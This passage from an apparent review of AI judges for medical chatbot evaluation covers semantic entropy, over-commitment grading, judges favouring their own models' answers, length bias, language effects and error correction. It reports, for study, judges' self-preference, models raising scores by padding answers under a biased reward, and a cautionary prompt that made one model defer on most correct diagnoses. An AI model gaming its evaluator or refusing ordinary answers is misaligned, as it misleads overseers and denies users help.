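Another method ignores the wording and measures how much the model's answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the same question to a model ten times, then had a language model group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" form one group, for example, and "gastric reflux" another. Semantic entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups:

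−Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. One of the paper's examples is the question of what sotorasib, a cancer drug, targets. The right answer is a mutation called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes says G12D. If six of ten answers say G12C and four say G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or 0.67. If all ten agree, it is 0, and if all ten differ, it is 2.3.

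Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy distinguished wrong from right answers with an average AUC of 0.79. Entropy based on exact wording reached 0.69, because it treats two phrasings of the same answer as disagreement. The advantage seems larger in medicine. In one set of results from *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.84 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.68 for the wording-based version. On trivia, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.76.

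Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. If the model learned an outdated dose and repeats it ten times, the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit and aim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

The method can also group answers wrongly. In one example, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Sometimes a similar distinction is essential, as between "5 mg" and "5 mg twice a day", so the right grouping depends on the question. Another drawback is the computation required, which *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) puts at ten times that of a single answer, plus the comparisons between answers.

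Long answers need more work, because ten versions of a page of advice will differ in what they mention even if the model is sure of every fact. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much the model's new answers to those questions varied.

Agreement between a model's answers doesn't show that the model had enough information. If a chatbot is asked ten times whether acetaminophen is safe for a baby and answers "yes" every time, the semantic entropy of its answers is 0, even though it hasn't been told the baby's age or which product is in the house.

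### Grading whether the caution fits the evidence

The third method is to ask a judge directly whether an answer is as cautious as the case requires. Jiang and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 5. An answer that expresses false certainty gets a 1. One that only adds a stock phrase such as "please consult a doctor" gets a 2, because it doesn't address what is uncertain about the case. To get a 3, an answer must name the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray. To get a 5, it must separate what is established from what is probable, possible or unresolved, and either suggest a sensible next step or explain why the question can't be settled yet.

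This score suits a single answer better than expected calibration error, which needs many answers with known outcomes. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't mean that answers the model qualifies with "probably" are right as often as that word implies.

Physicians themselves often disagree about whether a model's confidence is justified. In the HealthBench data analysed by Borgohain and Mariathas, graders disagreed in 30.0% of cases about whether the model sought the context it needed and in 19.2% about hedging, the highest and lowest rates among the seven groups of criteria. Physicians may find it easier to agree that an answer should sound less sure than that the model should have asked a question first.

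Some benchmarks score how well a model handles uncertainty without checking whether the judge scores this correctly. *IMCBench* (2026), which covers conversations about medical images, bases a third of its overall score on the handling of uncertainty. Two clinicians rated 35 conversations to help tune its judges, but they rated only safety and accuracy.

### Judging answers to half a question

Two 2026 studies by Koyar Afrasyab, a physician based in Sweden, compare judges with clinicians on over-commitment. Afrasyab is the sole author of both and founded the company that funded them. Both studies have a small clinical component, but they test the judges in several ways and report their weaknesses in unusual detail.

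*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50, and the same four models then judged all 200 answers. An answer passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a question.

Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab graded 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided.

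| Rater | Answers credited with appropriate uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| Afrasyab | 54% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

GPT-5.5 was the only judge clearly more lenient than both clinicians, although the paper concludes that judges in general are more permissive. The two clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47 with each other. Grok's was 0.55 with one and 0.45 with the other, so on this small sample it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

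Using a jury of four judges didn't solve the problem. All four passed 31 of the 50 answers, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of these and the more lenient one rejected five. Requiring only two judges to approve an answer let through 16 that the stricter clinician had rejected, twice as many as requiring all four. A comparison on 50 answers is only exploratory, but it agrees with the earlier calculation that a single objection should be enough to fail an answer when judges tend to miss problems.

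The 50 graded answers came from 33 different messages that had been crudely shortened. Of these messages, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 could still be answered and 7 were requests for tasks such as rewriting a text, with some messages in more than one group. One message ended "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini noted that the question seemed to be cut off, guessed the rest and firmly advised against using the cocaine. GPT-5.5, as judge, labelled this over-commitment, though many clinicians would probably accept the answer.

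Afrasyab therefore looked separately at 28 answers to clinical questions that did lack necessary information. The gap was wider there, with the judges passing 79% on average and the clinicians 46% and 68%. But there was no such gap for the 12 answers to messages that ended at a natural point, where the judges passed 79% and the clinicians 83% and 75%. Nearly all the leniency came from messages that broke off mid-word, which patients seldom send. Twelve answers are far too few to settle whether judges are lenient about realistic omissions, such as an unmentioned pregnancy, but the study is weaker evidence of this than its headline result suggests.

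Judges from other companies found that Claude over-committed in 8% of conversations and Gemini in 33%. GPT-5.5's rate was 14% when it judged itself and 30% when the other three judges did. The gap is partly due to GPT-5.5 judging every model leniently.

The study also included a test that needs no judge. On 300 exam questions, all four models chose the right option at least 92% of the time. Afrasyab then removed the patient's details and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The models still picked a definite answer in 9% to 22% of cases, even though the prompt mentioned that such an option might be right. Claude over-committed least in conversation but most often on this test. A model's tendency to over-commit evidently depends on the format of the question, so a single score won't describe it.

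### Judging a prompt that asks for caution

In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested whether a prompt can reduce over-commitment. The cautionary prompt told the model to list the evidence it had and lacked, decide whether it had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it did not. The standard prompt asked only for an accurate and safe answer. The same four models each answered 300 questions under both prompts. The questions came from physicians at work, HealthBench and a set of diagnostic cases, and most lacked some information.

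The main judge, a small model called GPT-5.4-nano, found over-commitment in 49.3% of answers under the standard prompt and 24.7% under the cautionary one. Claude Sonnet 5 regraded the same answers with the same rubric and found a drop of 13.1 points, about half as large. The two judges agreed on 67% of the 3,534 answers they both graded, with a kappa of 0.19. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 answers that Claude passed, and the reverse happened for 15.

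Three physicians then reviewed samples of the answers without seeing the judges' verdicts.

| Sample | Result |
|---|---|
| 120 answers, balanced across models and prompts | GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44%, the physicians' majority 6.7% |
| 90 answers, chosen to include many disputes between the judges | On all 46 disputed answers that could be assessed, two physicians sided with Claude |
| 72 answers, chosen to include more over-commitment | GPT-5.4-nano caught all 6 that the majority failed, but its specificity was only 55% |

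Afrasyab excluded the third physician's grades for the 90 answers. That physician had marked 88% of the answers as unsafe, compared with 6% in their first sample, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them.

GPT-5.4-nano was clearly too strict. Claude's verdicts were closer to the physicians', but the last sample contained only one over-committed answer that Claude had graded, so we don't know how many it misses and can't conclude that it is the better judge for safety. GPT-5.4-nano caught all six of the over-committed answers it graded, but with so few answers, the 95% interval for its sensitivity goes down to 61%.

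The paper's detailed results suggest a more basic fault, that GPT-5.4-nano reacted largely to how definite an answer was. Under the standard prompt, it found over-commitment in 64% of diagnostic cases with complete information, but in only 55% of cases with test results removed. A definite diagnosis is usually appropriate when the information is complete, so a judge that recognised insufficient evidence should have found over-commitment more often in the cases with results removed.

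This also casts doubt on the size of the improvement. The judge's specificity of 55% implies that it wrongly flagged 45% of acceptable answers. If that rate had held under both prompts, the judge could hardly have flagged only 24.7% of all answers under the cautionary one. It must have wrongly flagged fewer answers when they sounded cautious, which probably explains part of the measured fall in over-commitment.

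The cautionary prompt did change the models' behaviour, however. By the judge's count, the share of answers that asked for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8%. Afrasyab also ran two further versions of the prompt with the same section headings. The judge flagged 37.7% of answers when the prompt gave no instruction about caution and 79.8% when it told the models to commit to an answer, so the judge was not simply responding to the headings.

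### Why one judge is too lenient and another too strict

The judges passed too many answers in the deletion study, at least by the stricter clinician's standard, while GPT-5.4-nano failed too many in the prompt study. One reason is that the studies used different criteria for passing. In the deletion study, an answer could pass by doing any one of three things, so a lenient judge could pass any answer that contained a hedge or a question.

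The prompt study defines over-commitment in two ways. In its introduction, a definite answer to an incomplete case counts if it neither states uncertainty nor asks for the missing information. In its list of outcomes, failing to do either one is enough. Consider this reply to the mother asking about acetaminophen:

> Yes, it is generally safe for babies at the right dose. Ask your pharmacist if you're not sure.

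The reply hedges but doesn't ask for the baby's age or weight, so it passes under the first definition and fails under the second. Two judges could read the same rubric differently and both reach a defensible verdict.

Clinicians' standards shifted more than the judges' did. The clinicians failed 48% and 30% of answers in the deletion study, but by majority vote they failed only 6.7% in the balanced sample of the prompt study. Some of this drop is expected, because that sample included answers written under the cautionary prompt and cases with complete information. Different physicians, questions and definitions may account for the rest. A judge with a constant threshold could therefore look lenient in the deletion study and strict in the prompt study.

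Afrasyab suggests that the two clinicians in the deletion study may have held different but reasonable views of good practice. One physician wants to ask questions before giving any advice, while another gives advice immediately and explains what it depends on. If the clinicians differed in this way, improving the judge will not make it agree with both. The people running the evaluation have to choose a policy and write it into the rubric.

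A more specific rubric would also help. Afrasyab proposes separate grades for whether the answer identifies the gap, how specific its questions are, how far it over-commits, whether its interim advice is safe and whether it covers warning signs. For the acetaminophen question, the judge would check whether the reply includes questions about weight and product, and whether its advice is safe for a newborn.

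### Scoring caution together with usefulness

A model can avoid over-commitment entirely by never giving a definite answer. The prompt study measured this drawback on 330 pairs of answers to diagnostic cases with complete information and a known diagnosis. The share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, while the share of answers that deferred or declined to diagnose rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

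| Answering model | Over-commitment, standard → cautionary prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% → 27% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% → 15% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% → 6% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% → 51% | −58 points |

The paper describes Gemini's safety gain as small, but at 30 points it was the second largest. The prompt would look like a success for Gemini if over-commitment were the only measure, but Gemini's correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%. Gemini also accounts for most of the overall loss in correct diagnoses. The four models' losses average 19 points, but the paper reports an overall loss of 30, so Gemini must have contributed more than a quarter of the cases. GPT-5.4-mini was the only judge of which diagnoses were correct, and no clinician checked its verdicts.

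These figures allow a rough estimate of what the caution was worth. If every answer was either correct, wrong or a deferral, the share of wrong diagnoses fell from 7.0% to 3.3%. The prompt avoided 3.7 wrong diagnoses per 100 cases and gave up 30 correct ones. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 1 point, a deferral earns nothing and a wrong diagnosis costs k points. The average scores are then

- standard prompt: 0.803 − 0.070 × k
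- cautionary prompt: 0.503 − 0.033 × k

The cautionary prompt has a net benefit only if the penalty k is greater than about 8. A penalty that high might be reasonable for a missed heart attack, but not for a mild rash. When cases are incomplete, there are more errors to prevent and fewer correct diagnoses to lose, so a much lower penalty could justify the prompt.

Many ordinary benchmarks set k, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that these benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model always gains by guessing. With a penalty of k, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k ÷ (k + 1), which is 50% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 9. The penalty therefore sets how sure a model should be before it answers, and physicians can choose it separately for each kind of question.

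A fair test would use two versions of each case, one complete and one missing a single necessary fact but still fluent. The model would get credit only if it answered the complete version and asked for the missing fact in the other. For example, if a mother asking about a medicine dose gives her baby's age and weight and the concentration on the label, the model should tell her the dose or say that a baby this young needs to see a doctor first. If she leaves out the weight, it should ask for it. A model that always answers or always asks for more information would get no credit.

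## Do judges favour certain models, styles or languages?

A judge that is equally strict with every answer may give scores that are too low, but it can still rank the better model first. Comparisons become unreliable when a judge scores answers differently for reasons unrelated to their medical quality, such as which model wrote them, their length or their language.

### How leniency can look like favouritism

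A judge may give the same answer different grades on different runs. These differences are random, so averaging over many answers reduces their effect. A judge may also be lenient or strict in general, which moves every model's score in the same direction. A judge shows favouritism when it grades some answers higher than others of the same quality. Favouritism can change a ranking, and averaging over more answers doesn't remove it. Favouritism towards answers from the judge's own model, or from its developer's other models, is called self-preference.

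Suppose models A, B and C answer the same questions and then grade all the answers. Physicians would pass 70% of A's answers, 60% of B's and 50% of C's. Judge A is lenient, and its pass rate for every model is 10 percentage points too high. Judge B is accurate except on its own answers, where its pass rate is also 10 points too high. Judge C is always accurate.

| | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers |
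|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Judge B | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Judge C | 70% | 60% | 50% |

The obvious test for self-preference compares the pass rate a judge gives its own answers with the average pass rate the other two judges give those answers. By this test, A looks more biased than B, and C seems biased against itself. To correct for leniency, researchers can measure how the judge's pass rate differs from the others' on answers it didn't write, then subtract that from the first difference. This second comparison should exclude any judge grading its own answers.

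| Judge | Gap on its own answers | Gap on other models' answers | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| B | +5 | −5 | +10 |
| C | −5 | −5 | 0 |

A similar correction, for each judge's general leniency, changed the results in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. GPT-5.5 approved its own answers 16 points more often than the other three judges did, but this gap fell to 11 points after the correction. Gemini's gap rose from 5 points to 11 and Grok's from −5 to 4, while Claude's fell from 2 to −2. A test for self-preference across all four judges gave a P value of 0.04, the lowest possible with only 24 ways to match four judges to four models.

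### Self-preference with yes/no criteria

Narrow yes/no criteria should leave a judge less room for favouritism than an overall rating. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 models that both wrote answers and judged them. They measured how often each judge marked failed criteria as passed, then divided its rate for its own answers by its average rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A generally lenient judge has high rates for both, so most of its leniency cancels out.

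Objective criteria don't prevent self-preference. The team first used criteria that a computer program could check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether a piece of code passes a test. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of 20. GPT-5 was also the best programmer of the 12 models, so its remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot. The team therefore compared solutions that were about equally hard to grade. The ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, and in the easiest group GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failures.

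A program can't check HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges from different model families as the reference standard. GPT-5 wrongly passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of other models' failures, a ratio of 1.54. Six of the 12 judges had ratios above 1 and five had ratios below 1, including two Llama models at 0.71 and 0.80. The vote may have hidden some self-preference, because it included a model from GPT-5's family. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67. No physicians took part, so an error shared by most of the five judges would count as correct.

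Compared with its average treatment of all 12 models, GPT-5 gave its own answers a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, which could easily decide which of two leading models ranks first. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, gave its own answers a bonus of 10.9 points, but part of that may be leniency, which raises weaker models' scores more even when the judge treats all models alike. For example, if a judge passes half of the criteria that answers fail, a model that truly meets 40% of the criteria scores 70%, a gain of 30 points, while one that meets 70% scores 85%, a gain of 15.

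Gemma 3 4B was one of the weaker answering models and a very lenient judge that wrongly passed 48% of other models' failures. Its ratio of 1.16 is a better guide to its self-preference than its bonus. GPT-5 had the highest score of the 12 models, so leniency would have lowered its score relative to the others. GPT-5's bonus is therefore more convincing evidence of favouritism.

Self-preference also varied with the subject. Grading its own answer raised a judge's odds of a wrong pass about twice as much on criteria about emergency referrals as on criteria with no assigned theme (95% interval 1.2 to 3.9). Physicians also disagree more than usual about emergency referrals, so benchmarks can rely less on either kind of grader there.

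A jury of five judges, deciding by majority vote, reduced the problem on the coding tests but did not remove it. The ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to 4. On the instruction tests, the vote produced no clear reduction for any of the five.

### Ranking answers to clinicians' questions

Rankings avoid the problem of leniency because even a judge that would score every answer highly has to put one last. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with their sources hidden. The team compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven.

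The places in this table follow from the paper's win rates and rank differences. First place is best, and the last column uses a scale from 0 to 5.

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place from the other judges | Its score for its own answers, compared with the others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +0.67 |
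| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The other judges put GPT-5.6 Sol's answers slightly below the middle of the list, while Sol usually put them first or second. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers so highly that its gap, which looks modest, could hardly have been larger.

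Comparing scores instead of rankings would have given a different picture, because GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top. It evidently scores all answers strictly, and other models' answers more strictly than its own.

Hiding the models' names did not reduce the gap, which averaged 1.24 places on 200 questions with the names hidden and 1.15 on the same number with them shown. Removing the rubric didn't reduce it either, as the gap was 1.26 places on 100 questions without one. The gap was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

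Ansari and colleagues have not yet compared the rankings with physicians' views, so some judges may be right to rank their own answers as high as they did. But they can't all be right, because the places in a list of eight add up to 36, and the average places the judges gave their own answers add up to only about 27.

A model acting as a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, because it applies much the same standard when judging as when writing. A model with outdated information about a dose can therefore write the wrong dose and then approve it.

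### Why studies disagree about self-preference

Philipp and colleagues also had models judge their own answers in MedQADE, the German flashcard benchmark. Four of five judges marked their own answers as correct more often than judges from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers as correct 4 percentage points less often than judges from other families did.

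| Study | What the judge did | Did it see a reference answer? | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues | Ranked eight answers | No | 620 questions | All eight judges favoured themselves |
| Philipp and colleagues | Marked short answers right or wrong | Yes | 3,800 questions | Four of five favoured themselves, but the study did not subtract general leniency |
| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench test | Checked yes/no criteria | No, but it had physician-written criteria | 5,000 conversations | Six of 12 judges had ratios above 1 |
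| *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* | Decided whether an answer was suitably cautious | No | 50 conversations | Three of four had positive gaps after correction, with wide uncertainty |

A reference answer doesn't reliably prevent favouritism, since the MedQADE judges had one and still appeared biased. It may reduce favouritism, but measuring the effect would require testing the same judges with and without the reference. Some of the apparent favouritism in MedQADE could also be general leniency.

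The type of task probably matters more. Pombal and colleagues tested the same judges with different grading methods and found much stronger self-preference when the judges compared two answers directly than when they checked answers against criteria. Ansari and colleagues had judges rank eight answers, which is closer to a direct comparison and may help explain why they found such large effects.

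Small studies can easily miss self-preference, so finding no significant favouritism in a few dozen answers is weak evidence that there is none. If a judge passes 80% of 50 answers, the 95% interval extends about 11 points either way, and a bonus like GPT-5's on HealthBench would fall within the margin of error. Reliably detecting a 4-point shift would take roughly 800 answers, although a study that compares judges on the same answers could need fewer.

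The choice of judges could also change the result. In the ranking study, judges differed from each other far more than medical specialties did. OpenAI's models had the highest self-preference in that study and on HealthBench, where the two Claude models had ratios slightly below 1. The OpenAI models' self-preference is a concern because, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite, they are the most common judges in medical benchmarking.

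The simplest precaution is to use judges from developers with no model in the comparison. If that isn't possible, researchers can exclude judges from the same family as the model being scored. But different sets of judges then score different models, so researchers also have to correct for differences in the judges' leniency.

### Longer answers get higher scores

In the ranking study, an answer twice as long as another tended to rank 1.31 places higher and score 0.59 points more on the 0-to-5 scale. The analysis compared answers to the same question rated by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote them. In simulated consultations with four or more visible turns, an answer twice as long tended to rank nearly three places higher.

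Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, because answering a doctor's question often requires a dose, its exceptions and a follow-up plan. The study lacks the physicians' ratings needed to separate useful detail from padding. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions, so at least some judges evidently reward length itself.

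Length doesn't explain self-preference. Judges favoured themselves less on their longer answers to clinicians' questions, but more in their longer consultations. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that the self-preference ratio rose modestly, from 0.96 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers to 1.10 for the longest.

HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, but useful detail can still raise a response's score. Suppose a rubric has a maximum of 30 points and one criterion is worth 5. Meeting that criterion adds about 17 points out of 100, so an extra 500-character paragraph raises the expected score only if it has at least a 9% chance of meeting it. A warning that the patient clearly needs has a much higher chance than that.

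The deduction for length may be too small for answers of moderate length. In the ranking study, the advantage of longer answers comes to about 12 points per doubling on a 100-point scale. HealthBench Professional's rule deducts about 6 points when an answer grows from 2,000 to 4,000 characters, and about another 12 when it grows from 4,000 to 8,000. If judges rewarded length equally on both tests, a model could still gain by doubling a 2,000-character answer. The comparison is rough because the tests use different rubrics, but it shows why a fixed deduction needs checking against physicians' preferences.

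### Writing styles and patient groups

Judges can also distort comparisons between groups of patients. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with invented mental health patients who differed in gender, race, medical history and writing style. The team comes from Johns Hopkins University and Raytheon BBN, which holds one of the CARE awards. Three models wrote 29,256 answers, and the judges made about 684,000 evaluations of them.

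In one test, three judges labelled whether each answer recommended care at home, a visit to a clinic or emergency department, or further resources such as a test or specialist. Their average kappa with each other was only 0.118. Much of the disagreement came from a Llama 3 model, which labelled nearly every answer as recommending both home care and a visit. The kappa between the other two judges, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, was 0.48 on home care and 0.375 on further resources.

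Those two judges still came to opposite conclusions about the same answers, which the Llama model gave to questions in eighth-grade English. Some of the questions were short on detail and others were carefully detailed. According to OLMo, the answers recommended a visit more often when the question lacked detail, while according to Qwen they did so less often. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher with only one judge could have published either result with apparent confidence.

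A significance test assumes the judge's verdicts are correct and checks only whether a difference could be due to which answers were sampled. Adding more answers makes the result more precise but doesn't correct for a judge that misreads certain kinds of advice. In this evaluation the judges saw only the answers, so a patient's writing style could influence them only through the wording of the reply.

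The same test found no significant differences in recommended treatment by gender or race. Judges that disagree so much could miss a real difference, so this is weak evidence that chatbots treat these groups equally. No clinician labelled the answers, so the study can't show which judge was right. The judges were small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and stronger ones may agree more. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree, which would at least have exposed the contradiction.

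### English and Kinyarwanda

*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* tested judges on real questions from community health workers in Rwanda who wanted help with clinical decisions. Five language models and six expert clinicians rated answers written by people and by AI, using 11 criteria adapted from the framework for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave ratings equivalent to the clinicians' on only four of the 11 criteria. Combining judges into juries added one more criterion. GPT-5 was consistently too critical and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient.

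The judges did substantially worse in Kinyarwanda, the country's main language, than in English. They were also less cost-effective, perhaps partly because language models usually split text in less common languages into more pieces, and developers charge by the piece. The study's judges date from 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Lower accuracy in a language can have a similar effect to favouritism towards English, though the two are different. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers 10% of the time in both English and Kinyarwanda, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 in English and 0.7 in Kinyarwanda. The judge would flag 18% of the English answers as bad and 34% of the Kinyarwanda answers.

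| | English | Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers correctly flagged, per 100 answers | 9 | 7 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged, per 100 answers | 9 | 27 |
| Total flagged | 18 | 34 |

The chatbot seems almost twice as bad in Kinyarwanda, although its real error rate is the same in both languages. Differences in quality between chatbots would also be harder to detect in Kinyarwanda. If a second chatbot gave bad answers 20% of the time, the measured gap between the two would be 8 points in English but only 4 in Kinyarwanda. A hospital or health ministry therefore needs expert labels in each language it plans to use.

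The study describes expert clinicians as highly inconsistent raters and suggests that the field may need to rethink what "correctness" means. So a judge that failed to match the clinicians on seven criteria wasn't necessarily wrong on all seven. But the judges' difficulty with Kinyarwanda can't be dismissed in the same way, because health workers need answers that are correct in the language they use.

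### Training a model on a judge's scores

Judges can also help train answering models. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pombal and colleagues cite several projects that use verdicts on rubric criteria as the reward, including *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025).

General leniency does little harm when training compares answers to the same question, because adding 10 points to every answer leaves their order unchanged. Favouritism is much more serious because if the judge prefers long answers, for example, the model can raise its score by writing more without improving its medical advice. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make such problems worse, but they haven't tested this in training.

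When a judge's scores are used to select the best answer, part of the apparent gain can come from errors in the scores. Suppose a model writes eight answers to each question. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's errors have the same standard deviation. The answer with the highest score will, on average, score about 20 points above the typical answer, but its true quality will be only about 10 points higher. If the judge's errors are random, grading the selected answers again will show an average gain of about 10 points. But if the errors come from a consistent bias towards longer answers, grading them again with the same judge will still show a gain of about 20 points.

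Some qualities are harder to reward accurately than others. *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses clinical rubrics to train models to support decisions about hospital patients. Its main judge, Qwen3-32B, had a kappa with clinicians of 0.53 on accuracy but only 0.24 on communication quality. If half of all answers deserved a pass, these figures would mean raw agreement of about 77% and 62%. In that case, clinicians would disagree with nearly four in ten of the communication verdicts used to reward a model. The project's final judge uses rubrics that clinicians have edited, which can improve the criteria but doesn't ensure that the judge applies them as a clinician would.

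Training on a judge's scores also can't teach a model to avoid errors the judge doesn't detect. If an answer with a hundredfold overdose earns the same reward as the correct version, as in Farrow and colleagues' example, training does not favour the correct one.

Models trained on automated grades can still show gains when checked against physician review. With MedVAL, this was mainly true of weaker models that learned from a stronger model's grades, and the models being trained were judges rather than models that answer questions.

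Regrading answers with a different judge is an easy first check on a reported gain. In Afrasyab's study of a cautionary prompt, the improvement was only about half as large when a judge from another developer graded the answers. That study changed a prompt rather than training a model, but a model trained to score well with one judge could show the same pattern. Agreement between two judges isn't enough, because both may favour long or confident answers. Physicians should also compare answers from before and after training without knowing which are which, and count dangerous errors separately from their overall preference. If the new answers are much longer, they should also compare versions of similar length.

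## How can a judge's errors be corrected in the reported score?

Physicians can't check every verdict from a judge, but they can label a sample of the answers it scored. Comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts shows how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, and evaluators can use this to adjust the overall score. This correction makes the average more accurate but doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

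### Correcting with known error rates

The answers a judge flags are a mixture of bad answers it has caught and good answers it has wrongly flagged. If π is the true share of bad answers, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, the flagged share q is

q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the rate correction:

π = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges.

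In the earlier example of a chatbot tested in English and Kinyarwanda, the judge flagged 18% and 34% of the answers, although 10% were bad in each language. The formula recovers the true rate from the judge's sensitivity and specificity (both 0.9 in English and 0.7 in Kinyarwanda):

- English: (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8 = 10%
- Kinyarwanda: (0.34 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 10%

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies errors in the other numbers. If the evaluators had measured the specificity in Kinyarwanda as 0.75 instead of 0.70, the corrected rate would have been 20%, twice the true rate.

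### When the error rates don't carry over

Afrasyab's study of a cautionary prompt shows how the formula can fail. The table takes the sensitivity (1.00) and specificity (0.55) from the sample enriched with over-committed answers and applies them to the shares of answers that the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged.

| Prompt | Flagged by the judge | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.3% | (0.493 + 0.55 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = 8% |
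| Cautionary | 24.7% | (0.247 + 0.55 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = −37% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the judge's error rates from the enriched sample can't apply to answers written under the cautionary prompt. The judge's specificity under that prompt must have been at least 0.75, since it flagged only 24.7% of all answers.

The corrected rate of 8% for the standard prompt is also very uncertain. The sensitivity estimate comes from only six over-committed answers, and its 95% interval extends down to 0.61, which would give a corrected rate of 27%. The specificity interval, 0.42 to 0.67, would by itself allow any corrected rate from zero to 24%.

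The judge's strictness also seems to have depended on which model wrote the answer. It flagged Gemini's answers 54 percentage points more often than the second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, but flagged Grok's only 5 points more often, so no single specificity could correct both models' scores. Afrasyab advises treating the judge's results as evidence of the direction of a change, not as absolute rates.

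### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It takes the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's scores on a labelled sample:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + (human average − judge's average on the sample)

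Suppose a judge flags 30% of 10,000 answers. Physicians label a random 100 of them and find that 10% are bad, while the judge flags 28% of the same 100. The judge's rate is 18 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate is 30 − 18 = 12%. The same calculation works for scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

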